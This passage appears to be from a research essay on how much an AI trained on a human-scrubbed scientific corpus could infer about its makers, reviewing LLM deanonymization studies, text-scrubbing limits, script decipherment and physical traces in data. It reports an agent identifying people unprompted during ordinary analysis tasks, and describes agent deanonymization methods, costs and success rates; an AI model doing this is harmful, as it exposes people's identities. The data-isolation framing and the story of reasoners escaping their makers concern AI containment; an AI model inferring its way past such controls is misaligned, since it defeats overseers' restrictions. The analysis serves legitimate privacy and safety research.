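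Larger models inferred more from the same comments, as Christiano's objection to hiding information would predict. The smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, got 51% of the labels right, and the version with 70 billion got 66%. But some inferences don't require a large model. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple classifiers could detect signs of sensitive attributes in Reddit comments, though their performance varied by forum. By contrast, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4 that inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user.

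### From attributes to names

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can infer facts about a person, such as that they are a nurse in Melbourne, and also identify who they are. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so that the correct identities were known. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed direct identifiers such as names, account names and personal web addresses. An agent (a language model that can use tools such as web search) then tried to identify the person from what remained.

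The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. But the summaries still included the names of institutions and of people the user knew, so they were scrubbed less thoroughly than the corpus would be.

Another experiment shows more clearly what reasoning adds. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, their full method found 45.1% of them. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. A version that used language models to summarize and compare profiles, but not to reason about the most likely candidates, found 4.4%. The Netflix attack was at a disadvantage because it was designed for tables of ratings and here had to work from a fixed list of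 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. A skilled investigator would presumably have done much better than 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues think their method relies on the same clues an investigator would use, and that the main change is the cost.

As with film ratings, a larger pool of candidates offered only modest protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The amount of text mattered more. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the method tried to match users across two sets of posts. Recall at the same precision was 3.1% for users with only one film mentioned in both sets and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

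Lermen and colleagues caution that their recall figures may be too high for the average user. People who link their accounts to their real names probably don't mind being found, and may reveal more than someone trying to stay hidden. The researchers expect precision to fall less, since an attacker can decline to answer when the evidence is weak. They also suspect that the models had seen Hacker News posts in training, but memory alone would not explain why more reasoning improved the results.

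Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that general-purpose agents can sometimes match attacks that experts once had to design. They gave agents two film ratings with errors added and asked which of 1,000 Netflix subscribers had made them. GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original algorithm, or 60.2% when the algorithm was allowed to tolerate larger errors in dates. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, so the advantage depends on the model. The researchers also chose 40 AOL search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out people who had searched for their own names. An agent identified ten of these users, and the researchers confirmed each match against public evidence. Because the 40 were chosen as promising cases, this rate can't be applied to AOL's users as a whole.

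More worryingly, in test cases that Ko and colleagues constructed, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was an ordinary analysis and nobody had asked it to identify anyone. When told to respect privacy, the agents identified people less often but also did worse at their assigned tasks.

Reasoning is much less useful for identifying a writer without other text to compare. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify who wrote each of 1,000 news articles. When the agent had only web search and its own knowledge, its list of 20 candidates included the true author 1.2% of the time. Adding a prepared database of other articles by many of the same journalists raised this to 78.1%.

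### The interviews with scientists

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. The model found the right publication for six of the 24 interviews (25%). Some of these publications were theses, which identify the interviewee outright because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

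Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the matches correct. The careers of the other two contradicted something in the interviews. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but they also tried more interviews, and the success rate is almost the same, at 27% against 25%.

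Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues asked the scientists to confirm the matches. Li compared methods, timelines and teams by hand, and left out a seventh likely match because the paper seemed to still be under review. Lermen and colleagues say the exact accuracy of both attacks is impossible to verify. Even if all nine of their matches are right, they identified only 7% of the 125 scientists. Li points out that this share could grow as more of the projects are published and models improve.

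Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". So the interviews are a poor test of how well careful scrubbing could work, but they are better evidence about which clues matter. The scientists' descriptions of their methods and results were often enough for the agents, which didn't depend on a name that Anthropic had overlooked.

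### How much meaning survives

Counting the names that a scrubber removes can make it look better than it is. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much meaning was left. It assumed that an attacker knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the record. Software used these facts to find the most similar record in the scrubbed collection, and a language model then scored how much of the original information that record still contained. The test data were patient descriptions from medical exam questions and real conversations between people and chatbots.

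After Microsoft's tool for removing personal information had scrubbed the patient descriptions, an attack still recovered 74% of the information in them, compared with 85% from untouched records. The second figure is below 100% because the attack sometimes picked the wrong record. The 74% includes symptoms and test results, which a tool of this kind is supposed to leave in, so a fairer measure is how often the attacker found the right patient. With three facts, the attacker did so 92% of the time in untouched records and 79% of the time after scrubbing.

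Language models can also scrub text better than such tools. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, had a model guess personal attributes from a text, rewrite the text to remove the clues behind its guesses, and repeat both steps. Across 13 models, this protected people better than commercial tools did and kept the text more useful. When Xin and colleagues tried three rounds of the method on the patient descriptions, the surviving information fell to 47%, and the attacker found the right patient 54% of the time.

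That is a real improvement, but it depends on telling the model what to look for, in this case eight attributes such as age, sex and occupation. An attacker who knew facts from the start of a record, which usually gives the patient's age, sex and main complaint, found the right patient 39% of the time. With facts from the end, such as laboratory results, the rate was 64%.

The rewriting also made the text less useful. A language model answered 69% of the medical questions correctly with the original patient descriptions and 44% without them. It scored 67% with descriptions scrubbed by Microsoft's tool and 62% with the rewritten ones. The rewriting therefore removed more than a quarter of the descriptions' 25-point benefit, yet over half the patients could still be found. On the chatbot conversations, the rewriting caused no measurable loss, but that test checked only whether the mix of topics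 stayed the same.

### When the subject matter identifies

Removing explicit identifiers can leave text just as useful. The support assistant in *RAGAL* even gave better answers after the masking, because it stopped copying details from old cases into new ones. Scrubbing removes more useful content when the subject itself identifies the person. Li observes that a research project works as a quasi-identifier, since it combines specialized terms, an unusual problem and a distinctive contribution. To hide which project a scientist is describing, an editor would have to cut most of what makes the interview worth reading. Lermen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forums, where the posts that identify people are also the reason others visit.

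*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued before these experiments that scrubbing free text would either leave too much or remove almost everything. Its reasoning resembles Narayanan and Shmatikov's objection to fixed lists of identifiers. The paper also accepts that scrubbing reduces the risk by some unknown amount. The later tests support both claims, since the best rewriter cut the attacker's success from 92% to 54% without making the patient descriptions useless.

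The same conflict arises in the scrubbed corpus. A developer could easily delete the authors' names and the hospital from a paper on how a malaria parasite becomes resistant to a drug. But the paper is about the parasite, the drug and the doses, and from these a reader could infer that somebody wants to kill the parasite without killing its host. Removing those details would mean dropping the paper, and doing so consistently would remove whole subjects from the corpus.

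## Do these attacks carry over to a learner that has never been told of humans?

A reader can tell that the malaria paper is about curing somebody because the reader already knows about patients and doctors. Similarly, GPT-4 could place a Reddit user in Melbourne because it had learned from other text where drivers make hook turns. All the attackers so far had background knowledge like this. A model trained from scratch on the scrubbed corpus would have much less of it, so we can't assume it would succeed at the same rate.

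### What the attacker has and the learner lacks

Before Sweeney opened the hospital data, she knew that each record described a person, that people have birth dates, and that the governor's record was probably included. She also had a voter list with names. The isolated learner has no such list and starts without the concept of a person.

The attacks hardly carry over for the names of particular people. Linkage fails without a second source. In Zhang and Zhang's test, even an agent that could search the web hardly ever found a journalist when it had no other articles to compare. A surname is also close to arbitrary, since nothing in physics or biology makes one more likely than another. If the scrubber has removed a name everywhere, the learner can't recover it by reasoning.

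These attacks carry over better to facts about a population than to facts about an individual, because many records reflect the same population fact. Suppose each paper raises the odds of the true answer to some question about its makers, relative to the main rival answer, by only 1%. A single paper is then very weak evidence, but a thousand independent papers would multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and the corpus has a million papers. Real papers are not independent, because scientists copy one another's methods and phrases, and a habit that a whole field shares may count as little more than one observation. Even so, a fact about all humans can have far more evidence behind it than the identity of one patient.

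The learner also doesn't need to be as precise. An attacker who identifies the governor's neighbour instead of the governor has failed, but a learner that put its makers' body temperature between 30 and 45 °C would know something useful about their biochemistry. If it began by treating every temperature from 0 to 100 °C as equally likely, narrowing the range that far would take less than 3 bits of evidence, compared with 28.3 bits to single out one American.

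The missing list of candidates is a more serious obstacle. In the Netflix attack, a few more facts make up for a vastly larger pool of candidates. The same arithmetic would help a learner choose among a huge number of theories about its makers, but only if the right theory is among them. A system that never considers that social primates wrote its training data can't become confident of it, however much supporting evidence the papers contain.

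### Where auxiliary information could come from

The learner's closest substitute for the voter list is the rest of the corpus. Its studies of mice describe animals that remember where food was, fight over rank and work for rewards. A learner that suspected that evolved animals wrote the papers could start from this detailed account of one mammal and compare it with many other species. The substitute is crude because the corpus describes humans' relatives but not humans themselves.

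Even without having met a human, the learner could use general theory to narrow the possibilities further. By the laws of thermodynamics, its makers must take in energy, and if natural selection produced them, they probably avoid injury, compete for resources and favour their kin. But such reasoning mostly yields what evolved agents have in common, so it is more useful for levels 2 and 3 than for level 4. A learner might deduce that its makers care about status, but it could hardly deduce that they find puns funny or that a tired reviewer judges a grant application by its first page.

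Users' questions can fill some of these gaps because they come from humans. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. An ordinary request will usually reveal less than that, because users aren't trying to answer the learner's questions. But a system that is allowed to ask for clarification can choose what to find out, so a developer who forbade it to ask would remove its most efficient way of learning about humans from users.

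### Ancient scripts as a test case

Decipherment is probably the closest example of people trying to understand text without knowing who wrote it. Scholars could not read Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, for more than fifty years after its discovery at Knossos on Crete. In July 1952, Michael Ventris announced that its language was Greek (Judson, *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*). He had built on the work of Alice Kober. Both had looked for patterns in where signs occurred and how they changed, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026).

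Those patterns revealed structure, but the link to Greek let scholars read the tablets, because they already knew what Greek words meant. Ventris could recognize *poimēn* (shepherd) and *kerameus* (potter). Even then, he had sound values for only about two-thirds of the signs. Judson notes that nearly one-sixth still have no certain value, often because too few examples survive.

Linear A, the script from which Linear B developed, remains undeciphered. Scholars can guess how some 60 signs sounded, because Linear B uses them too, but they don't know what the words mean. In Trounson (2019), *How do you crack the code to a lost ancient script?*, the linguist Brent Davis compares deciphering Linear A to walking a tightrope anchored at only one end. Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, argues that every decipherment of an ancient language has needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known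 related language, and that Linear A has neither.

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language. He reportedly assigned values to 40 signs and compiled a 408-word lexicon, using AI-built programs to test his guesses. In August, Adkins described the claim as still under review. She warns that only about 7,500 characters of Linear A survive, so few that almost any hypothesis will match some of the text.

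Davis's latest work shows that a good match can mean little when the values were chosen to produce it. Altuntaş (2026), writing for the news site Arkeonews, reports that Davis gave trial sound values to the 45 signs on a clay disk from Crete. He chose them to maximise the share of distinct pairs of neighbouring signs within words that also occur in Linear A. That share reached 94%, but Davis does not call the result a decipherment.

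Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, tested how easily a search finds language in texts that contain none. He generated 3,000 short inscriptions whose signs stood for things like gods, offices and goods, not sounds or words. A program then tried to assign letters to the signs so that the inscriptions would split into dictionary words. It could "read" 83% of the texts as English, 88% as Sanskrit and 68% as Tamil.

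On inscriptions not used in the search, these figures fell to 74%, 61% and 44%, though random assignments scored below 10%. Testing on held-back text can therefore catch some false readings, but a reading that does fairly well may still be wrong. The sign values were also unstable. In a more permissive version of the Sanskrit test, Raghavendra repeated the search on six resamples of the corpus. Each of the six solutions gave readings for more than 93% of the texts, but they agreed on only 9% of the sign values.

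A recent claim to have read the Indus script, from ancient Pakistan and northwest India, has the same problem. In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions, and that Tamil fit best. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that a critic ran Japanese through the same code and could read a seal as Japanese too. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) puts the longest continuous Indus text at 17 signs, and texts that short allow many rival readings.

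These failures are some comfort to a developer who wants an ignorant system, but the scrubbed corpus differs from the tablets in two ways, the first of which is size. At 200 sentences per paper and about 150 characters per sentence, it would contain 30 billion characters, some four million times as many as survive in Linear A. More text makes coincidences easier to rule out. When the scholar Desset began work on Linear Elamite, another undeciphered script, he first concluded that he needed more examples, according to National Geographic's *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world*.

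The other difference is subject matter. Adkins argues that a model could become fluent in Minoan, the language of Linear A, without knowing what any word refers to. That is plausible for lists of unknown goods but less so for physics papers, where the equations and measurements constrain one another. A learner that can predict the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits has much of what it needs to use the word "hydrogen" correctly, so physics could provide part of the link between words and what they refer to that Linear A lacks. It would help less with words like "promising" or "elegant", which depend on how the makers judge things.

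Scholars have also learned something about the Minoans without reading their language, for example that many Linear A tablets are inventories. But it helps that the scholars are human and know why people count goods. Language Log's *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016) cautions that signals from real aliens might fall outside anything our experience of other humans leads us to expect. The isolated learner could face the same problem with us, since humans would be alien to it.

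### Matching two languages without a dictionary

Computers can sometimes match an unknown language to a known one without any translated examples. In 2019, Luo, Cao and Barzilay built a system that looks for cognates, words in two languages that descend from the same older word. It compares words by their characters and by the contexts they occur in. Discover's *AI is Coming Closer to Deciphering Lost Languages* reports that it correctly translated more than two-thirds of the cognates in Linear B. Scholars had already deciphered Linear B, so the researchers could check the answers and knew to compare it with Greek.

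Finding the right related language is often the hardest part. MIT News described a later algorithm that can estimate how closely two languages are related. The researchers applied it to Iberian, an ancient language whose relatives scholars still dispute. Basque and Latin were closer to Iberian than the other candidates, but both were too different to count as relatives. The algorithm could reject the candidates on its list but couldn't identify a relative outside it.

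Other methods compare the overall shape of two vocabularies instead of relying on cognates. A model can represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The words of a language then form a cloud of points. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017) rotated one language's cloud to match another's as closely as possible, then paired the words that landed near each other. This worked well for English and Spanish. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) found that the method failed almost completely for English with Estonian or Finnish, and also did badly when the two sets of texts came from different subject areas.

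Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied the idea to the internal representations of different AI models. They had one model's embeddings of some texts, but not the texts or access to the model. They translated the embeddings into a second model's representation and could then infer some of what the texts were about.

These methods assume that the two clouds have similar shapes, which is reasonable when people describing the same world produced both. The isolated learner has only one cloud, from the scrubbed corpus, and nothing to match it to until users start talking to it. It might then match what it learned about rewards and rivalry in mice to how its users behave, but none of these experiments tested anything like this.

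The more prior knowledge an algorithm has, the less data it needs, according to Cao, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM. The isolated learner would have very little knowledge of people but a lot of data. Whether the data can make up for the missing knowledge depends partly on how well the learner reasons.

### How little data an ideal reasoner needs

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a good enough reasoner would need very little data. In his story, stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The average IQ in this world is 140 by our standards, and people as smart as Einstein are common. Over a month and a half, they receive 4,194,304 bits. They notice that the pattern nearly repeats after 16,384 bits and conclude that it forms a grid. After years of work, they have two main theories. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in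 a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, whose cells change according to fixed rules.

Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the automaton theories. People work out the senders' physics and psychology, and eventually talk the senders into giving them internet access, which they use to build nanomachines in the senders' world. The senders never suspect this because they had assumed that nobody could learn so much from so little. The people in the story are in much the same position as an isolated learner, and scrubbing the data is supposed to prevent the learner from escaping as they did.

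Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to inference. One more bit eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, repeated data add nothing, and data carry no information about anything they are uncorrelated with. He thinks these limits are far above anything humans achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. In its usual form, the method gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, then updates the weights on the data. A theory that takes 1,000 more bits to write down than its rival starts at a disadvantage of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, but 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour would cancel that. No real computer can run the method, because it requires infinite computing power.

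His boldest example is a superintelligence that watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he writes, it would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading theory. The blogger titotal challenged this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that many different worlds would fit the same few observations.

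Arithmetic supports the objection. Three frames give three heights, which determine a single acceleration, so constant gravity fits them exactly. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance, but over a one-metre fall the pull on the apple changes by only one part in three million. That would move the apple by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and the corrections from relativity are hundreds of times smaller. A webcam could not detect either effect. The frames might also come from a video game, whose programmer would most likely have used constant gravity because it takes less code.

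Yudkowsky is right that the theoretical limits are high, but titotal's argument about the apple is stronger. Real frames contain millions of bits about light, shadows and surfaces, while a program for the laws of physics might be quite short. But a reasoner with no experience of the world would also have to infer the camera, the room and the planet, and describing those could take far more bits than the laws. Even in Yudkowsky's story, years of brilliant work left two rival theories, and it took new data to choose between them.

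The scrubbed corpus is much larger than three frames or even the alien message, so the learner's main problem is not a shortage of data. The objection about rival worlds still applies to any human feature that doesn't affect the papers. If we had four toes on each foot, research on superconductors would presumably look the same, so no reader could infer from it how many toes we have. But many papers would probably be different if we couldn't see red or lived for only ten years.

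### What the data determine and what a learner can extract

The mutual information between the corpus and a fact about humans limits how much any learner, however intelligent, can infer about that fact. More computing power can bring a learner closer to this limit, but only new data can raise it. Users' questions are new data, so they matter even for an ideal reasoner.

A learner with limited computing power may learn far less than the data allow in principle. Encryption is the clearest example. English text is so redundant that, by Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy, about 40 letters encrypted with a 128-bit key usually have only one sensible reading. The encrypted text then determines the message, but a computer testing a trillion keys per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Scrubbing a corpus gives no comparable protection, because it doesn't scramble what it leaves behind.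 If thousands of papers treat about 20 °C as a normal room temperature, a learner can find that by counting.

Most facts about humans are probably harder to recover from the data than a simple count but easier than an encrypted message. In training, a language model mainly learns regularities that help it predict many tokens. A theory about who wrote the papers might slightly improve a few predictions, while the same parameters could improve many more by encoding some chemistry. The model could therefore finish training with all the relevant clues but no theory that connects them. It might still connect them later if it can reason at length.

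Today's models can extract a lot by reasoning about text. In Lermen and colleagues' matching experiment, most of the matches depended on reasoning about the most likely candidates. But those models had learned from vast amounts of human writing, so the result mainly shows how well reasoning works when a system already knows what people are like. The Indus and Linear A claims also relied on AI trained on human text, and on people who chose which languages to try, and neither has led to an accepted reading. An isolated learner would have more text than those decipherers had, but would know far less about what to look for.

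## What traces of people and Earth remain in scientific data?

The traces that remain in sanitized data come from choices scientists made long before anyone removed names from it. They used units suited to Earth, built instruments near railways and kitchens, and studied diseases that people catch.

### Units and round numbers

Physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a caesium atom, and the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Nobody starting from physics alone would pick such numbers. A learner could guess that people chose them to match units they already used. It would be right, since the second began as 1/86,400 of a day and the metre as a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. But it couldn't work out the planet's size from the metre without guessing what people had measured and what they had divided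 it by.

A reader can infer level 3 facts, those about the makers' planet and bodies, from other constants with almost no guesswork. Papers use 9.81 m/s² for the acceleration of a falling object and 101,325 pascals for standard pressure. Dividing the pressure by the acceleration gives about 10,300 kg of air above each square metre of ground. Chemists who run a reaction "in air" often give its composition, roughly 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen. Biology papers report that mice in constant darkness keep to an activity cycle of nearly 24 hours, which is a good estimate of the length of the day.

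Base ten is weaker evidence. It fits makers with ten fingers, particularly as many vertebrates in the corpus have five digits on a limb. But the same makers divide an hour into 60 minutes and a circle into 360 degrees, so their choice of numbers doesn't always reflect their anatomy.

Rounding habits give information at level 4, which concerns how the makers think and act. Heating a sample for 30 minutes will be far more common than heating it for 31, though nothing in chemistry favours the rounder number. Statistical thresholds could also reveal motives. Many fields treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If many more published results fell just below 5% than just above it, a learner could infer that the makers gain something from significant results.

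### Instruments that pick up their surroundings

A sensitive instrument can record events that its builders never meant to measure. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) ran in a 27-kilometre underground ring near Geneva. To measure the mass of the Z boson, a short-lived particle, its physicists had to know the energy of their beams very precisely. *Polarization and Centre-of-mass Energy Calibration at FCC-ee* (Blondel, Janot et al., 2019) explains that a small percentage change in the ring's circumference changed the beam energy by a percentage about 5,000 times as large. Stretching the ring by one millimetre therefore shifted the energy by about 10 million electronvolts (MeV), while the final uncertainty on the Z mass was only 2.1 MeV.

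The Moon and Sun stretch the ground as well as the sea, and this changed LEP's circumference by one millimetre during a test at new moon in November 1992 (Wenninger, 2017, slides). Drifts over weeks and months most likely came from changes in groundwater and the level of Lake Geneva. The Large Hadron Collider, which now occupies the same tunnel, has detected the tides too, along with an earthquake in New Zealand.

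With enough energy readings, a learner could use physics alone to work out that the planet has a moon, which is a level 3 fact. The Moon's tides peak every 12.42 hours and the Sun's every 12.00, so they reinforce each other every 14.8 days. Twice that interval is 29.5 days, the time from one new moon to the next.

The effect of trains was harder to identify. In 1993 the physicists noticed random jumps in the beam energy that stopped for a few hours in the middle of the night. According to a first-hand account in the CERN Courier, one of them suspected aircraft and sat in a car park in the Jura mountains at 2 a.m. to check, but the planes had stopped landing hours before. The physicists learned the cause from a chance conversation with a railway engineer. Brun, Dehning and colleagues explain in *A newly observed effect affects the LEP beam energy* that some of the current that drove trains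 between Geneva and France leaked into the ground. It returned to the power station partly through the metal pipe that held LEP's beam, which disturbed the magnetic field that steered the particles. The physicists had seen no such noise in their first measurements because the railway workers were on strike at the time.

These physicists knew what trains were and still needed luck to identify them. An isolated learner might infer from the same readings that something on the planet drives large currents by day and pauses at night. That would be some evidence of organized activity, at level 2, but much weaker evidence of a railway, and weaker still of a strike.

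Published energies usually include corrections for effects like these, so the papers would contain few of the raw readings, but they do contain explanations of the corrections. *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance*, the final paper on the subject, lists the tides, the lake, rainfall in the Jura and the trains. A scrubber would have to cut that passage, leaving an unexplained correction in the middle of the analysis.

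The Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up interference from microwave ovens that staff used at lunch. Since 1998 it had recorded brief signals, called perytons, that looked somewhat like bursts from distant galaxies. Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, note that all 25 previously published perytons occurred during office hours, mostly on weekdays. In January 2015 the team detected three more, all between about 11:30 a.m. and 3 p.m. local time. A separate monitor recorded emission at the frequency of microwave ovens at the same moments.

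Running the ovens normally did not reliably produce perytons, but when the researchers opened the door while an oven was still heating, this caused a peryton about half the time. Of the 46 perytons at Parkes, 16 had arrived within seven minutes on one day in 1998. Eight of the 15 gaps between those 16 lasted almost exactly 22 seconds, which matches the time one of the ovens takes to switch its power on and off at a reduced setting.

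Someone who knows about lunch breaks can infer from these signals that people were impatient, which is a level 4 fact. A learner that has never heard of ovens would see only a machine that has a 22-second cycle and runs mostly at certain hours.

### A daily rhythm in a list of times

A learner can find such a preference with simple statistics. Suppose a paper includes a table of the times at which a detector registered stray signals, in seconds from an arbitrary start. To test for a cycle of length P, the learner wraps the times around a clock face on which one turn takes P. It draws an arrow of length 1 from the centre to each time and averages the arrows. For n times t₁ to tₙ, the length of the average is

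R = (1/n) |Σ exp(2πi tⱼ/P)|.

R is close to 0 if the signals arrive evenly around the clock, and 1 if they all arrive at the same point in the cycle. In the Rayleigh test, the probability that n random, independent times give an R at least this large is about exp(−nR²).

A weak daily rhythm might have R = 0.1. If the rate of signals rises and falls smoothly, it then peaks 20% above average and drops to 20% below. For the probability of a coincidence to be one in a million, nR² must equal ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so n is about 1,400. The measured R will vary somewhat, so a learner would need more than 1,400 signal times to be confident of finding the rhythm.

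A learner that doesn't know how long the day is would have to try many periods. If it tries a million, the false-alarm risk for each must be one in a trillion to keep the overall risk at one in a million. But ln(10¹²) is twice ln(10⁶), so it needs only twice as many recorded times, about 2,800.

Strong rhythms require far less data. Signals spread evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. have an R of about 0.83, and about 20 of them would reach one in a million if they were independent. The 16 perytons that arrived within seven minutes probably came from one person heating one meal, so they count for little more than a single event.

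The rhythm shows that something changes once every 24 hours, which is a level 3 fact about the planet, but it doesn't show what changes. Sunlight warming the electronics could produce the same pattern as staff arriving in the morning. A seven-day rhythm would be better evidence of makers with a shared schedule, because no natural cycle matches it exactly. The nearest is a quarter of the lunar month, at 7.4 days, and about five months of data would distinguish the two. Even then, the learner couldn't infer what the makers do on the quiet days or why they chose seven. A developer could remove these clues by deleting the times, but astronomers need exact times to study anything that pulses or orbits.

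### What scientists choose to study

What scientists choose to study leaves traces even in data that no instrument has disturbed. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,010 published structures of crystals that chemists had grown using amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. The chemists had used 415 different amines, but the most popular 17% appeared in 79% of the structures.

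Jia and colleagues tested whether popular amines work better than others and found no evidence that they do. They picked 55 commercially available amines, with no significant difference in cost between the popular and the other ones, and ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen quantities and acidity. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones (75%), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also examined 557 earlier reactions from their own laboratory, run by three students over three years. Nearly all were at pH 8, the value in the first published report, although the random experiments succeeded over a wide pH range.

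This trace reaches level 4 because it reflects a tendency to repeat what has worked for others. The researchers couldn't determine the psychology behind it. Chemists might find symmetrical molecules attractive, for example, or just remember them more easily. A learner would also have trouble recognizing this as a habit, because it would need to know that the neglected amines work equally well. Jia and colleagues needed experiments to establish that, and a learner with only the papers would have to predict it from chemistry.

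Chemists' choices of molecules can even point to particular research groups. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) tested whether a molecule's structure reveals who published it, using ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological effects. A simple classifier was trained on the work of 1,815 prolific authors, then tested on molecules whose core structures had not appeared in training. Its top prediction was one of the people who published the molecule 27% of the time, and its top five included one 60% of the time. Guessing the most prolific authors would have succeeded 0.03% and 0.15% of the time, respectively.

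A second model predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein, using the protein's name and the classifier's guesses about the author but not the molecule's structure. It did about as well as a model given the structure, though neither was very accurate. Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can predict results by learning which chemists work on which proteins. However, the guesses about authors also preserve a lot of information about the structure, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

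The classifier needed authors' names in training, and the scrubbed corpus has none. A learner could still sort molecules into clusters that seem to come from the same laboratory, which is strong evidence of many makers with different interests (level 2). The learner would approach level 5 in a limited sense, by recognizing a particular laboratory without knowing its name or location.

Biology data is the most tilted towards humans. Databases describe human proteins and diseases in far more detail than those of almost any other species. Deleting the human entries would not fix this, because much research on other animals is really about people. For example, scientists breed mice with human genes that cause a form of Alzheimer's disease, which ordinary mice don't develop. If a scrubber deletes the word "human" but leaves the gene's sequence, a learner can compare it with the genes of other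 species and conclude that it came from a close relative of the chimpanzee. The learner could also reasonably guess that the makers get the disease themselves, since they are trying to cure it and ordinary mice don't get it. That would be detailed level 3 knowledge, and as with the malaria paper, hiding it would mean removing the research itself.

### Words, examples and tokens

Some scientific terms are based on the limits of the makers' senses. Physicists call light "visible" if its wavelength is between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres, and they call sound above 20,000 cycles per second "ultrasound". A learner could infer from these terms what the makers see and hear, again at level 3. A scrubber could replace both words with neutral labels, but it would first have to recognize that they refer to people.

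Explanations reveal more about how the makers think. Physics textbooks begin with balls, ladders and carts because students find them easier than quantum mechanics, which is more fundamental but comes later. Research papers contain fewer such examples, but researchers still skip the steps they expect readers to follow and explain the ones they don't. Words like "surprisingly" mark results that the makers did not expect. From a million papers, a learner could build a rough picture of human intuition, which belongs to level 4. Deleting "surprisingly" is easy, but removing the order and emphasis of an argument would mean rewriting every paper as bare formulas and measurements, or replacing the papers with data that a program generates from rules alone.

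The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens before a model processes it, is a less obvious source of leaks. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (single characters in English) and counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the count and merge thousands of times. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and "the" may soon follow.

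The order of the merges depends on the text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used it to work backwards to the mixture of languages and sources in that text. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, a combination typical of computer code. Suppose that category i made up a share αᵢ of the text, and that a pair p occurs cᵢ(p) times in a standard-sized sample of that category. If the algorithm merged pair m at some step, then m must have been at least as frequent as every other pair p at that step:

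Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p).

Each merge adds many such inequalities, which together restrict the shares to a narrow range. When the researchers tested the method on tokenizers built from known mixtures, its squared error was between a hundred and a hundred thousand times smaller than that of two simpler methods. They then estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for GPT-3.5's, and 39% non-English languages for GPT-4o's.

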